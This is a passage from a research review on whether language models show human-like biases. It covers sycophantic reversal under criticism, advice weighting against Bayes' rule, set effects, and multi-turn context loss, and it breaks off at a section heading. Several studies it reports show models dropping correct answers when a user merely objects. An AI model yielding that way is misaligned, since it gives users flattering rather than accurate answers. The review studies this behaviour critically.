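A developer could narrow this down with several controls, all of which can be run by editing the conversation. The easiest is to put the same essay after the choice request in one conversation and after the no-choice request in another. Any remaining difference in the ratings can't come from the essay, so Claude's scores wouldn't be needed.

The requests should also come in many wordings, including polite orders and blunt offers of a choice, to separate the effect of politeness from that of being free to choose. Some should assign the side but offer a choice that doesn't matter, such as the essay's title. If that also widens the gap, then GPT-4o is responding to talk of choosing, regardless of whether it chose its position.

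The most informative control would also vary who the model is told wrote the essay. Researchers would present the same essay as the model's own or as someone else's, and say in each case whether the author had been free to choose the side. If choice matters equally in both cases, the effect has nothing to do with commitment. If it matters only for the model's own essays, Lehr and colleagues are right that the model treats its own choices differently, though a model that was only predicting how the assistant character would respond might do the same.

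Researchers could distinguish that from dissonance by having the model affirm a value in some of the conversations. People who affirm a value important to them, even one unrelated to the essay, shift their attitudes less afterwards. The usual explanation is that the affirmation protects their view of themselves, so the inconsistency bothers them less. If the model is only inferring the author's opinion of Putin, a paragraph by the same author about the value of friendship would have no obvious bearing on its estimate. The other conversations would need a neutral paragraph of the same length.

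## Standing by an answer and giving way to contradiction

If giving an answer commits a model to it, the model should resist when someone contradicts it. Models do sometimes keep to a first answer for no good reason, as Qwen3-4B did with its cylindrical tree. But they also drop correct answers when a user merely objects, which is the last thing we would expect from a committed speaker. We can call this a sycophantic reversal. (Simhi and colleagues studied a different question, whether sycophancy persists from turn to turn.)

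Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, looked for both behaviours in one experiment.

### Hiding the first answer

The main subject was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. It answered 2,000 questions with two options each, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. In a second turn, the researchers gave it advice they had made up and attributed to another model, then asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, picked the other option, or was blank ("xx"). The prompt also stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten.

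The transcript included Gemma's first answer in half the conditions and had "xx" in its place in the other half. When the answer was hidden, a "change of mind" only means that Gemma's second answer differed from one it could no longer read.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible to it and in 32.5% when the answer was hidden. It changed visible answers only when the advice opposed them, and did so in 39.2% of those cases. When the answer was hidden, Gemma changed it in 85.0% of cases with opposing advice. The averages also imply that Gemma changed a hidden answer about 12% of the time when the advice was blank, so its answers were unstable even without a challenge.

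This resembles choice-supportive bias in people. In a 2007 experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, people judged which of two ways some dots were moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the side they had picked.

Kumaran and colleagues also measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two letters, rescaled to match how often it was correct. With blank advice and a hidden answer, its final confidence was almost exactly right. With the answer visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on average, although the answer contained no new information.

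The table gives the percentage of answers that four models changed under opposing advice.

| Model | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | 36.2 |

With blank advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers but only 0.7% of its visible ones. When an adviser disagreed, however, it changed most of its visible answers. A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement, so it evidently couldn't use the advice at all.

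### How far advice should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the right response to opposing advice. If *p* is the model's confidence in its first answer and *r* is the adviser's accuracy, the new confidence should be

$$p'=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)r}$$

For a confidence of 0.80 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, this is

$$p'=\frac{0.80\times 0.30}{0.80\times 0.30+0.20\times 0.70}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx 0.63$$

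The model should become less sure but keep its answer. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. In this example, confidence would drop by 0.43 instead of 0.17, falling to about 0.37 and reversing the answer. This is only an illustration, because 2.58 is an average over many questions and levels of accuracy. Agreeing advice moved confidence about 1.1 times as far as it should have, so almost all of the overreaction was to disagreement.

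The ratio is also an awkward measure because it is undefined when the adviser is 50% accurate, where Bayes' rule allows no change, and can become huge when the allowed change is tiny. Kumaran and colleagues also found the confidence level at which Gemma switched half the time, which avoids this problem. According to the formula, a model should switch when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence, so the two columns below should match.

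| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 96% |

Gemma treated an adviser that was right 50% of the time roughly as if it were right 77% of the time, even though the prompt had explained that 50% was random chance.

These figures come from the hidden condition, but in ordinary conversations a model can see its earlier answers. When Gemma could see its answer, the ratio was 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing it. In our example, doubling the proper drop lowers confidence by 0.34 and the boost raises it by about 0.21, so the two errors nearly cancel and the model ends up at 0.67, close to the correct 0.63. Gemma's average confidence after opposing advice was also close with the answer shown, too high by 0.09, whereas it was too low by 0.30 with the answer hidden. The errors don't cancel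 in GPT-4o, whose confidence was too low by 0.25 even with the answer shown.

### People usually give advice too little weight

Psychologists measure advice-taking by asking for an estimate, showing the person somebody else's, and letting them revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that they move. This is the *w* of the anchoring formula, with the advice as the anchor. When two independent estimates are equally good, the best weight is 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice from advisers described as poor, 37% for neutral advisers and 48% for good ones. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes advice as the one area where research has consistently found that people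 underweight new information.

The closest human counterpart to the Gemma experiment is in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026). The 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots, saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, and then gave a final answer. A Bayesian model calculated the best use of the advice on each trial. People relied too much on their own judgement, even when told how accurate they and the adviser were.

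The human participants could see their own first answers, so their results have to be compared with those of models that were also shown theirs. In that condition, Gemma gave advice slightly too little weight, as people did, while GPT-4o gave it far too much. The results therefore don't support a general claim that people are too stubborn and models too easily swayed. Even where Gemma and people behaved similarly, their reasons may differ. One explanation of why people discount advice is that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Gemma's first answer was a single letter, so its transcript contained no reasons to favour.

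### Does the answer have to be the model's own?

The simplest explanation of choice-supportive bias in a model is that it copies the answer already in the transcript. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then replacing its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of the correct answers it had given itself, so it wasn't copying regardless of the question. Because the task was so easy, a visible answer could still influence the model on questions where its confidence is low.

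Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. Gemma changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones. This 16-point gap is only slightly smaller than the 19-point gap in the main experiment, which counts against this explanation.

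In the third control, which comes closest to a test of commitment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. In the Putin essays, by contrast, Cummins and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward an essay's position no matter who had written it.

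Gemma's response was the reverse of what the evidence justified. The other model's answer was new information and should have had some influence, whereas Gemma's own answer was not new. But the other model's accuracy was also given as "unknown" in the prompt, and the original prompt included no such warning about Gemma. Gemma may have ignored the other model's answer because of this warning rather than because another model wrote it. Stating the same accuracy for both models would distinguish these explanations.

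Even if authorship does matter, there are explanations other than a drive for consistency. Kumaran and colleagues also suggest that a visible answer may stand in for the evidence that produced it. A model that reads "My answer is b" in its own turn can infer that it had grounds for choosing b, much as Bem thought people infer their attitudes from their behavior. The inference would be weaker if the answer came from a stranger whose accuracy is unknown.

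*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also compares how models handle the same error in their own output and in outside material. Models often corrected the error when it came from outside but left it uncorrected in their own output, and this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the models tested.

The blind spot looks like commitment, but it is much too easy to reduce. Adding a word or phrase that normally introduces a correction reduced it by 89.3%, and even "But" and "However" helped. The benchmark's explanation is that the models' training data contained few examples of writers stopping to correct a mistake, so the models rarely produced such words after their own errors. It would be odd if a single conjunction could release a person from a commitment, but the effect is natural in a next-word predictor because "However" makes a correction a likely continuation.

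### What a challenge contains

A user who says "You're wrong, it's Paris" is both disagreeing and supplying an answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested these separately on short factual questions. Asking again or agreeing with the model almost never corrected a wrong answer. Supplying the correct answer often did, with or without the words "you are wrong", and supplying a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers into wrong ones. Saying only "I think that's wrong" unsettled correct answers but rarely corrected wrong ones.

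Tran also followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Starting a fresh chat, where the model could no longer see its first answer, corrected none of them, so the transcript wasn't what kept these errors in place. Telling the model the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95% of them, depending on the phrasing.

A challenge that gives no reason helps more when the model can work through the question before answering again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply before giving a final answer. The results for Qwen3-4B on the same 1,000 general-knowledge questions were as follows.

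| Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

More room didn't make the model stand its ground. It abandoned more correct answers than before, but it corrected far more wrong ones. If *a* is the accuracy before the challenge, *k* the share of right answers abandoned and *c* the share of wrong answers corrected, accuracy changes by

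$$\Delta=(1-a)c-ak$$

so a challenge helps when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). With long replies, this threshold for Qwen3-4B is 76%, and its accuracy was 66%. A study that counts only abandoned right answers would have called the model more sycophantic with long replies, just when the challenge was doing it the most good. Tran's questions asked for brief answers and offered no options to choose between, which may be why empty challenges repaired so little there. Gemma's final answers were also limited to a letter, so its overreaction may not carry over to models that reason first. OpenAI's o1-preview did reason, but it still changed 81.8% of its hidden answers under opposing advice.

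The source and strength of the argument matter too. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. They then showed each model its rating and a counter-claim, attributed to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization and backed by evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large trial. Models moved towards the counter-claim when the original claim was overstated or too absolute, but moved little when it was clearly false. Qi and Lerman found no consistent backfire, in which a challenge pushes a model further away from the counter-claim.

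"Little" needs some care because Qi and Lerman divide each shift by the product of two ratings from 1 to 4, one for the source and one for the evidence. A model that moved one full step in all 16 combinations would average about 0.27, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.264 on the clearly false claims. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.024, which is much closer to immunity. The study also related persuasion to two measures of internal uncertainty. The reliable correlations were 0.18 in Qwen and 0.19 in Llama, so uncertainty accounted for less than 4% of the variation in either model.

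Qi and Lerman describe all this as resolving cognitive dissonance, which in their framework can happen through persuasion, backfire or immunity. A model can hardly respond in any other way, so no result could have counted against this description. A test of dissonance would also have to compare a model's own stance with someone else's, which their design doesn't do.

One result looks more like a committed speaker holding a position more firmly when opposed. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models discussed moral questions with three other agents. Three of the five more capable models became most confident in their position when one agent supported them and two opposed them. GPT-4o's confidence rose by 0.27 in that case, but by only 0.13 when all three agreed with it. Yet GPT-4o gave up most of its visible answers about latitude, so how far it yields depends on the task.

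### Training to please

The usual explanation of sycophantic reversal is preference training, a part of post-training. People, or models that imitate their judgements, compare pairs of replies, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. If those judgements favour agreement, the model learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models often rate a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one.

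Kumaran and colleagues consider this explanation but think it is incomplete. A model that merely deferred to others should give too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, but Gemma overreacted only to disagreement. Preference training also doesn't obviously explain why a model would keep an answer it can see when the advice opposes it.

A more direct test measures the same model before and after preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* with three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. In one test, they challenged the models with rebuttals ranging from simple disagreement to arguments with citations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models then dropped. Instruction tuning means training on requests paired with good replies.

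| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

The base models, which had not yet been trained to please users, gave way most. Preference training increased reversals in only one of the three. Across this test and two others, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

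Next-word prediction could produce some of this yielding, because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection should then lower confidence in an answer from 0.80 to 0.16/0.28, or about 0.57, even if it contains no argument. Lowering confidence would therefore be justified in a model that has learned this pattern from text, but the pattern would not justify it when the objection comes from an adviser whose stated accuracy is 50%.

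In Yang and colleagues' other two tests, the models did become more likely to please the user, but most of the increase came during instruction tuning. The share of replies that agreed with the user's stated opinions rose from about 72% in the base models to 80–92%. A score for flattering or overly gentle personal advice rose from 41–53% to 75–84%. So post-training made these models more agreeable in general but made most of them less likely to give up a correct answer.

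This is good evidence against preference training as the main cause of reversals in these three models. But all three are small, and commercial models may go through much heavier preference training. The high figures for base models may also be partly noise, since a base model might change many of its answers without any rebuttal. Kumaran and colleagues suggested running their experiment on models not trained on human preferences. The versions that Yang and colleagues used would allow this, and the blank-advice condition would show how often each one changes its answer when nobody objects.

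## Set effects: keeping a method that no longer fits

A model that gives up an answer when someone objects may still keep the method that produced it. The standard demonstration of this in people uses water jars. Someone has jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units (call them A, B and C) and has to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

$$B-A-2C=127-21-6=100$$

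In 1942, Abraham Luchins gave people several water-jar problems that could be solved by filling jar B, then pouring off A once and C twice. He then gave them jars A, B and C holding 23, 49 and 3, with a target of 20. The practised rule works here (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but filling A and pouring off C once is much shorter (23 − 3 = 20). Most people who had practised used the long rule, while nearly everyone without practice used the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the practised rule gives 42. The short rule still works (28 − 3 = 25), but many of the practised people failed to find it.

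People in a set still solve the second problem correctly, so only their method reveals the set. A study that scores only final answers must therefore use problems like the third to detect it.

The human findings also suggest what to look for in models. More practice generally strengthens the set. Meeting a problem that the old rule cannot solve weakens the set, and after such a problem more of Luchins's participants used the short rule, though far from all did. Luchins also had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers as a warning, which helped some of them.

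Set effects differ from functional fixedness, perseveration and habit. Functional fixedness is difficulty in seeing a new use for a familiar object. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, for example, people given a box full of tacks tend not to think of using the box as a shelf. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) groups functional fixedness with mental sets as a form of cognitive fixation, but functional fixedness doesn't require recent practice with a method. Perseveration means repeating a response after feedback has shown it to be wrong. A habit builds up over months or years and doesn't depend on the last few problems.

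### Sets in the context and habits in the weights

The difference between a set and a habit matters most for models. Suppose a model reads six solved jar problems and then uses the long rule on a seventh. If it uses the short rule once we delete the six examples, those examples induced the set. Now suppose someone asks how a farmer can take one goat across a river in a boat that holds them both, and the model describes the several crossings from the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. This is a habit from training, so there are no examples to delete and a new conversation won't remove it.

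In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this second kind of error, which they call the Einstellung effect, in medical diagnosis. They built 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. The second story in each pair repeats most of the first but swaps in symptoms that point to a different disease. A model makes this error if it diagnoses the first story correctly but gives the same diagnosis for the second. The models receive no practice cases.

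The published rates let us work out what each model did with the second story when it had got the first one right.

| Model | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave the new diagnosis | Gave some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 29% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the set-effect error least often of the three models, but it found the new diagnosis no more often than GPT-5 did because it made more errors of other kinds.

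GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also judged, along with DeepSeek-R1, whether each altered story pointed to the new disease. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of the three models agreed that it did. So for every pair, GPT-5 or Gemini (or both) had accepted the new diagnosis when someone proposed it, yet neither produced it very often when asked an open question. People in a set similarly follow the short solution easily once somebody points it out.

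It is less clear that a habit causes these errors. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute them to strong expectations learned in training, and the errors clustered in diseases such as pulmonary embolism, whose symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions. But the researchers chose cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable, and most of the altered story still matches the old diagnosis. A model that matched stories to diseases by overall resemblance would make the same errors even if it did not favour common diseases. GPT-5 missed the decisive symptoms entirely in over 35% of its errors, which would fit either explanation.

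*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) is better evidence that expectations learned in training can override a known result. It tested models on the effects of policies, including some that contradict common sense. Writing out the reasoning multiplied the odds of a right answer by only about 5 for counter-intuitive findings, compared with about 17 for other findings. One case was a famous experiment in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres began to fine them for it. Models got this right only 39% of the time, because their training led them to favour what usually happens over the famous, correct answer. How often other researchers had cited a finding made no reliable difference, so the models weren't just reciting well-known results.

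### The puzzle studies of 2023 to 2025

Early studies of set effects in models mostly tested something slightly different from keeping a method that no longer fits. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, used walls from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues, some chosen to mislead, into four groups of four. One wall contains Churchill, Marx and Castro, which suggest a group of historical figures that isn't in the solution. GPT-4 solved at most 7 of 494 walls, while the show's contestants solved 285.

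To test whether the false trails were responsible, the researchers randomly swapped groups of clues between walls, which kept each group intact but broke up the planned false trails. GPT-4 then solved up to 68 walls, a large improvement but still less than a quarter of what people managed with the false trails in place. Most of its difficulty must therefore have come from something else, such as not knowing the connections. The false trails are also part of the puzzle itself, whereas Luchins's participants were misled only by a rule that had been working.

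Adding solved walls to the prompt made little difference to GPT-4, which solved 6 with no examples and 3 with ten. On much easier walls without distractions, it solved 471 with no examples but only 279 with three. This drop could be a set effect if the examples led GPT-4 to look for cleverer connections than the easy walls contained. But GPT-3.5 solved more of the same walls with three examples than with none (415 against 337), so the explanation is doubtful.

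Han, Song and colleagues (2024) came closer to Luchins's design in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, although their inspiration was a study of infants. Babies of around eight to twelve months who have repeatedly found a toy under box A often reach for A again after watching someone put the toy under box B. In the text version, a model reads several two-option questions whose answer is always A, then gets one whose answer is B. The table gives the percentage of arithmetic questions each model answered correctly after ordinary examples and after examples whose answer was always A.

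| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62 → 22 | 42 → 14 | 32 → 8 | 36 → 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 32 → 36 | 36 → 42 | 36 → 32 | 28 → 24 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 64 → 88 | 72 → 90 | 76 → 92 | 86 → 92 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 66 → 68 | 56 → 50 | 56 → 44 | 50 → 28 |

Han and colleagues conclude that more examples make the error worse. Qwen1.5 72B fits this well, going from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 22 as the number of examples grew. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 83.3%, is the relative fall from 36% to 6% for Llama 3 8B with 25 examples. In percentage points, however, that model lost more with three examples (40) than with 25 (30).

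Llama 3 70B also scored only 28% to 36% after ordinary examples, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so something was wrong before any set could form. Qwen1.5 7B improved when it should have got worse, which Han and colleagues attribute to a bias between the letters A and B. Such a bias could affect the comparison because the final answer is always B after the all-A examples but not after the ordinary ones. A follow-up experiment with 80 examples and five options avoided this problem by making E the correct final answer in both conditions. Both Llama 3 models still did worse when none of the examples had E as the answer.

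A sensible predictor could make the same error. Suppose it has no idea how often the examiner makes A the right answer, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* examples that are all A, it should expect A over B by odds of *n* + 1 to 1 before it reads the next question. If the question alone would make it believe B with probability *q*, its overall odds for B are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{1}{n+1}$$

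With *q* = 0.9, the probability of B is 69% after three examples and 26% after 25. With *q* = 0.99, it is still 79% after 25. The effect grows with the number of examples and is most harmful where the model is least sure. This matches another of Han and colleagues' findings, that performance hardly fell on science questions, where the models scored 90% or more. But the growth with more examples can't show whether the model has anything like a human set, because plain prediction would produce it too.

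Llama 3 8B scored higher when asked to explain its reasoning, but its score still fell from 36% after three all-A examples to 18% after 25. When it gave only answers, it scored 22% and 6%. Han and colleagues found almost no effect in people, but they tested only four mathematics students.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) is the only paper that tested whether practice with a long method stops a model from using a short one. It used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the 7 on both sides and add 5 and 9. Other sums, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, don't have this shortcut. Three models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o) solved six problems of each kind, with or without first seeing examples of the other kind.

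Correct solutions took one step when the models gave only an answer and three when the prompt asked for reasoning, regardless of order. Luchins's effect is a difference between practised and fresh solvers, and this experiment didn't find one. Haq and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the extra steps that the models have mental sets, but a model that writes more steps when asked to reason is following its instructions.

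The accuracy scores don't help either, because the printed answer key contains mistakes. It gives 15 as the answer to both 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6 and 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, when the answers are 16 and 19. It also gives a wrong answer to one of the longer problems. A perfect solver marked against this key would score 4 out of 6 on the shortcut problems and 5 out of 6 on the others. With reasoning, GPT-4o got exactly those scores in every condition, so it probably made no mistakes.

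### When the rule changes

Luchins's third problem shows people that their rule has stopped working. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test does this repeatedly. Players sort cards by colour, shape or number. They aren't told which rule applies, only whether each choice was right. After 10 to 15 cards, the rule changes without warning. Psychologists use the test to measure perseveration, and patients with frontal lobe damage often keep sorting by the old rule.

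de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave a text version to six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. With instructions like those that people get, the models were right on 12% to 32% of cards, compared with 77% for healthy adults. Explaining the rules and a strategy raised the best scores to about 50%.

Keeping the old rule doesn't explain these poor scores, since only 2% to 9% of the models' choices were perseverative errors, against 12% for people. A player who picked one of the three rules at random on every turn would be right about a third of the time, roughly as often as most of the models. Such a player would also follow the previous rule by accident on more than a quarter of turns, so either many of the models' choices matched no rule or the study counted perseveration narrowly. In either case, a model can keep following an old rule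 only if it learned that rule first. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose slightly after each change and then fell sharply, as if it had found the rule and lost it again.

Reasoning models had the same trouble. Qwen3 8B, which scored 47% with the human instructions, had just received positive feedback when it wrote "But maybe the rule changed?" People need a failure to break their set, but this model was ready to abandon a rule that had just worked. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did no better than the ordinary version, although the same training raised its accuracy from 47% to 91% when the task was to name the middle letter in a row and ignore the conflicting letters around it. Writing out its reasoning seems to help a small model more with ignoring a distraction in a single prompt than with keeping track of a rule over a hundred turns. All of these models are small or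 old by the standards of late 2026, and larger reasoning models may do much better.

### Facts that arrive late

Many users leave facts out of their first message to a chatbot and supply them later. Laban and Hayashi measured an average performance loss of 39% under these conditions. They ran each task ten times. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs of the same task more than doubled. A set could produce this pattern if the model begins each run with a somewhat random assumption and then keeps it, whether or not it is right.

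Splitting a task across two messages was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote replies that were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The true loss may be larger than 39%, because models that answered early could make several attempts, and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

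Some newer models lose less, but not all do. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, scoring each task from 0 to 1.

| Model | Loss when facts arrive over several messages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

GPT-5.6 Luna still showed a loss, but it was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B are also newer than GPT-4o, but they lost slightly more than GPT-4o did. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received everything at once, but its loss was not the smallest. In another setting, *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of up to 65%.

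A drop in performance over several messages doesn't by itself show that a model is stuck in a method. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models remain capable but misread what users want when a request arrives in fragments. They reduced the drop by adding a mediator that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. Unclear messages probably account for some of the drop. But in Laban and Hayashi's test, restating every fact at the end recovered only about half of the performance GPT-4o had lost, so its earlier replies were evidently still hurting its performance after the user had made everything clear.

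### Contextual inertia

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the *MedEinst* group) attributes most of the loss to those replies. It defines contextual inertia as a tendency to keep to earlier reasoning after new information has made it partly wrong. Other researchers call similar effects contextual drag and conversational inertia.

Their first piece of evidence is that a model's final reply usually followed the reasoning of its previous one very closely, and about as closely when the conversation ended in a wrong answer as when it ended in a right one. The model doesn't seem to keep good reasoning more faithfully than bad. For the second, they collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer although the model could usually solve the same problem from a single message. They sorted these failures into three groups. In the first, the model repeated an error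 from an earlier reply. In the second, the earlier replies were reasonable at the time but became misleading when new facts arrived. In the third, the failure began in the last reply. The first two groups made up 70% to 90% or more of the failures.

GPT-4o did the sorting from finished transcripts, which show that an error appears twice but not why. The first error may have caused the second, or the same weakness may have produced both. Leaving out problems that the model often got wrong in a single message makes a shared weakness less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that gets a problem right 75% of the time still gets it wrong 25% of the time without an earlier error to cause it.

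Removing the earlier replies tests the cause more directly. When Li and colleagues replaced them all with "Acknowledged", 303 of 595 failed conversations (51%) succeeded. This is well below 70%, although the models and tasks were different and some of the 303 would have succeeded on a second try anyway. The replacement also made 195 of 1,329 successful conversations (15%) fail.

Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. But each conversation had about six replies to try, and most individual replacements (58%) changed nothing. Replacing early replies helped slightly more than replacing late ones, though a reply's distance from the end made almost no difference. If a set grew stronger with each use, we might expect the latest replies to matter most, so this looks more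 like the lasting effect of a bad early assumption than a habit that builds up with practice.

### Corrections and new facts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of conversation. In one, the user adds facts one at a time. In the other, the user states the whole problem with some wrong values and then corrects them. The correction is the closest match here to Luchins's third problem, because the user tells the model directly that its old answer no longer holds. The table gives the percentage of arithmetic problems that four small models solved, before and after two kinds of training.

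| Model | Facts added: untrained | Ordinary training | Anchor training | Facts corrected: untrained | Ordinary training | Anchor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

All four untrained models did better with corrections than with added facts. One reason may be that a correction changes the numbers but usually not the method. A model that has worked through the whole problem can put in the new value and repeat its steps, much as Luchins's participants could repeat the long rule on jars where it still worked. When facts arrive one by one, the model starts using a method before it has the whole problem, so keeping that method is more likely to be a mistake. We therefore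 can't tell from these results whether being told of an error breaks a set. Testing that would require corrections that make the old method fail but leave another that works, as Luchins's third problem does.

### Training against the single-message answer

Both kinds of training in the table use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Ordinary training rewards only correct final answers. Anchor training adds a second reward, based on how probable the original model would find the reply if it had read all the facts in one message:

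$$R_s=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\log P(\text{reply}\mid \text{all facts in one message})\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the reply, so long replies aren't penalised for their length. The second reward favours replies that read as though the muddled conversation had never happened, which in effect makes the clean-slate run a training target. Its weight is small enough that a correct reply always counts as better than average.

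Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. On added facts, ordinary training raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 16.5 points, and the anchor added another 5.4. On corrections, the anchor added at most two points for any model and slightly lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score. Even so, the anchor seems to have changed the behaviour it was meant to change. After training, the models still followed their earlier reasoning closely in conversations where the untrained model had reached a right answer, but less closely where it had reached a wrong one. A version trained on the anchor alone, without being told which answers were correct, also narrowed the gap.

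*Found in Conversation* (2026) similarly trained five models on their own single-message behaviour and found that most of this kind of loss could be recovered. Luo and colleagues trained models to keep a short running memory in place of the full conversation. These models outperformed ones trained on full histories even when both received the full history, so the training had changed how they used earlier replies as well as reducing how much they had to read. The human comparison gives little guidance here because it suggests giving warnings and fresh problems, while these methods change the models' weights and leave the conversation as it was.

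Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anchor training can work only if the model's single-message answer is good. It can't remove a habit learned in training, of the kind *MedEinst* tests for, because a model with that habit makes the same mistake when it gets all the information in one message.

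## What it shows when a model reproduces a human bias

Researchers who find a human pattern in a model's answers often conclude that the model shares the human bias. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) gave several models scenarios meant to cause cognitive dissonance and tests of framing and moral judgement, and concluded that the models' behaviour mirrors "human cognitive tendencies". Another language model scored the responses for dissonance, partly by how much they contradicted themselves. But a model that answered at random would also contradict itself often, so counting contradictions can't detect the discomfort that defines dissonance.

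Most papers leave the full inference unstated. It goes roughly like this:

1. People answer in a certain pattern because they have a certain bias.
2. The model answers in the same pattern.
3. The bias explains the model's pattern better than anything else does.
4. The model therefore has the bias, and will act as biased people do in other situations too.

Researchers first need to check that people show the bias, because some famous human findings, such as the claim that thinking about professors improves trivia scores, did not replicate in larger studies.

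### How often the human result appears

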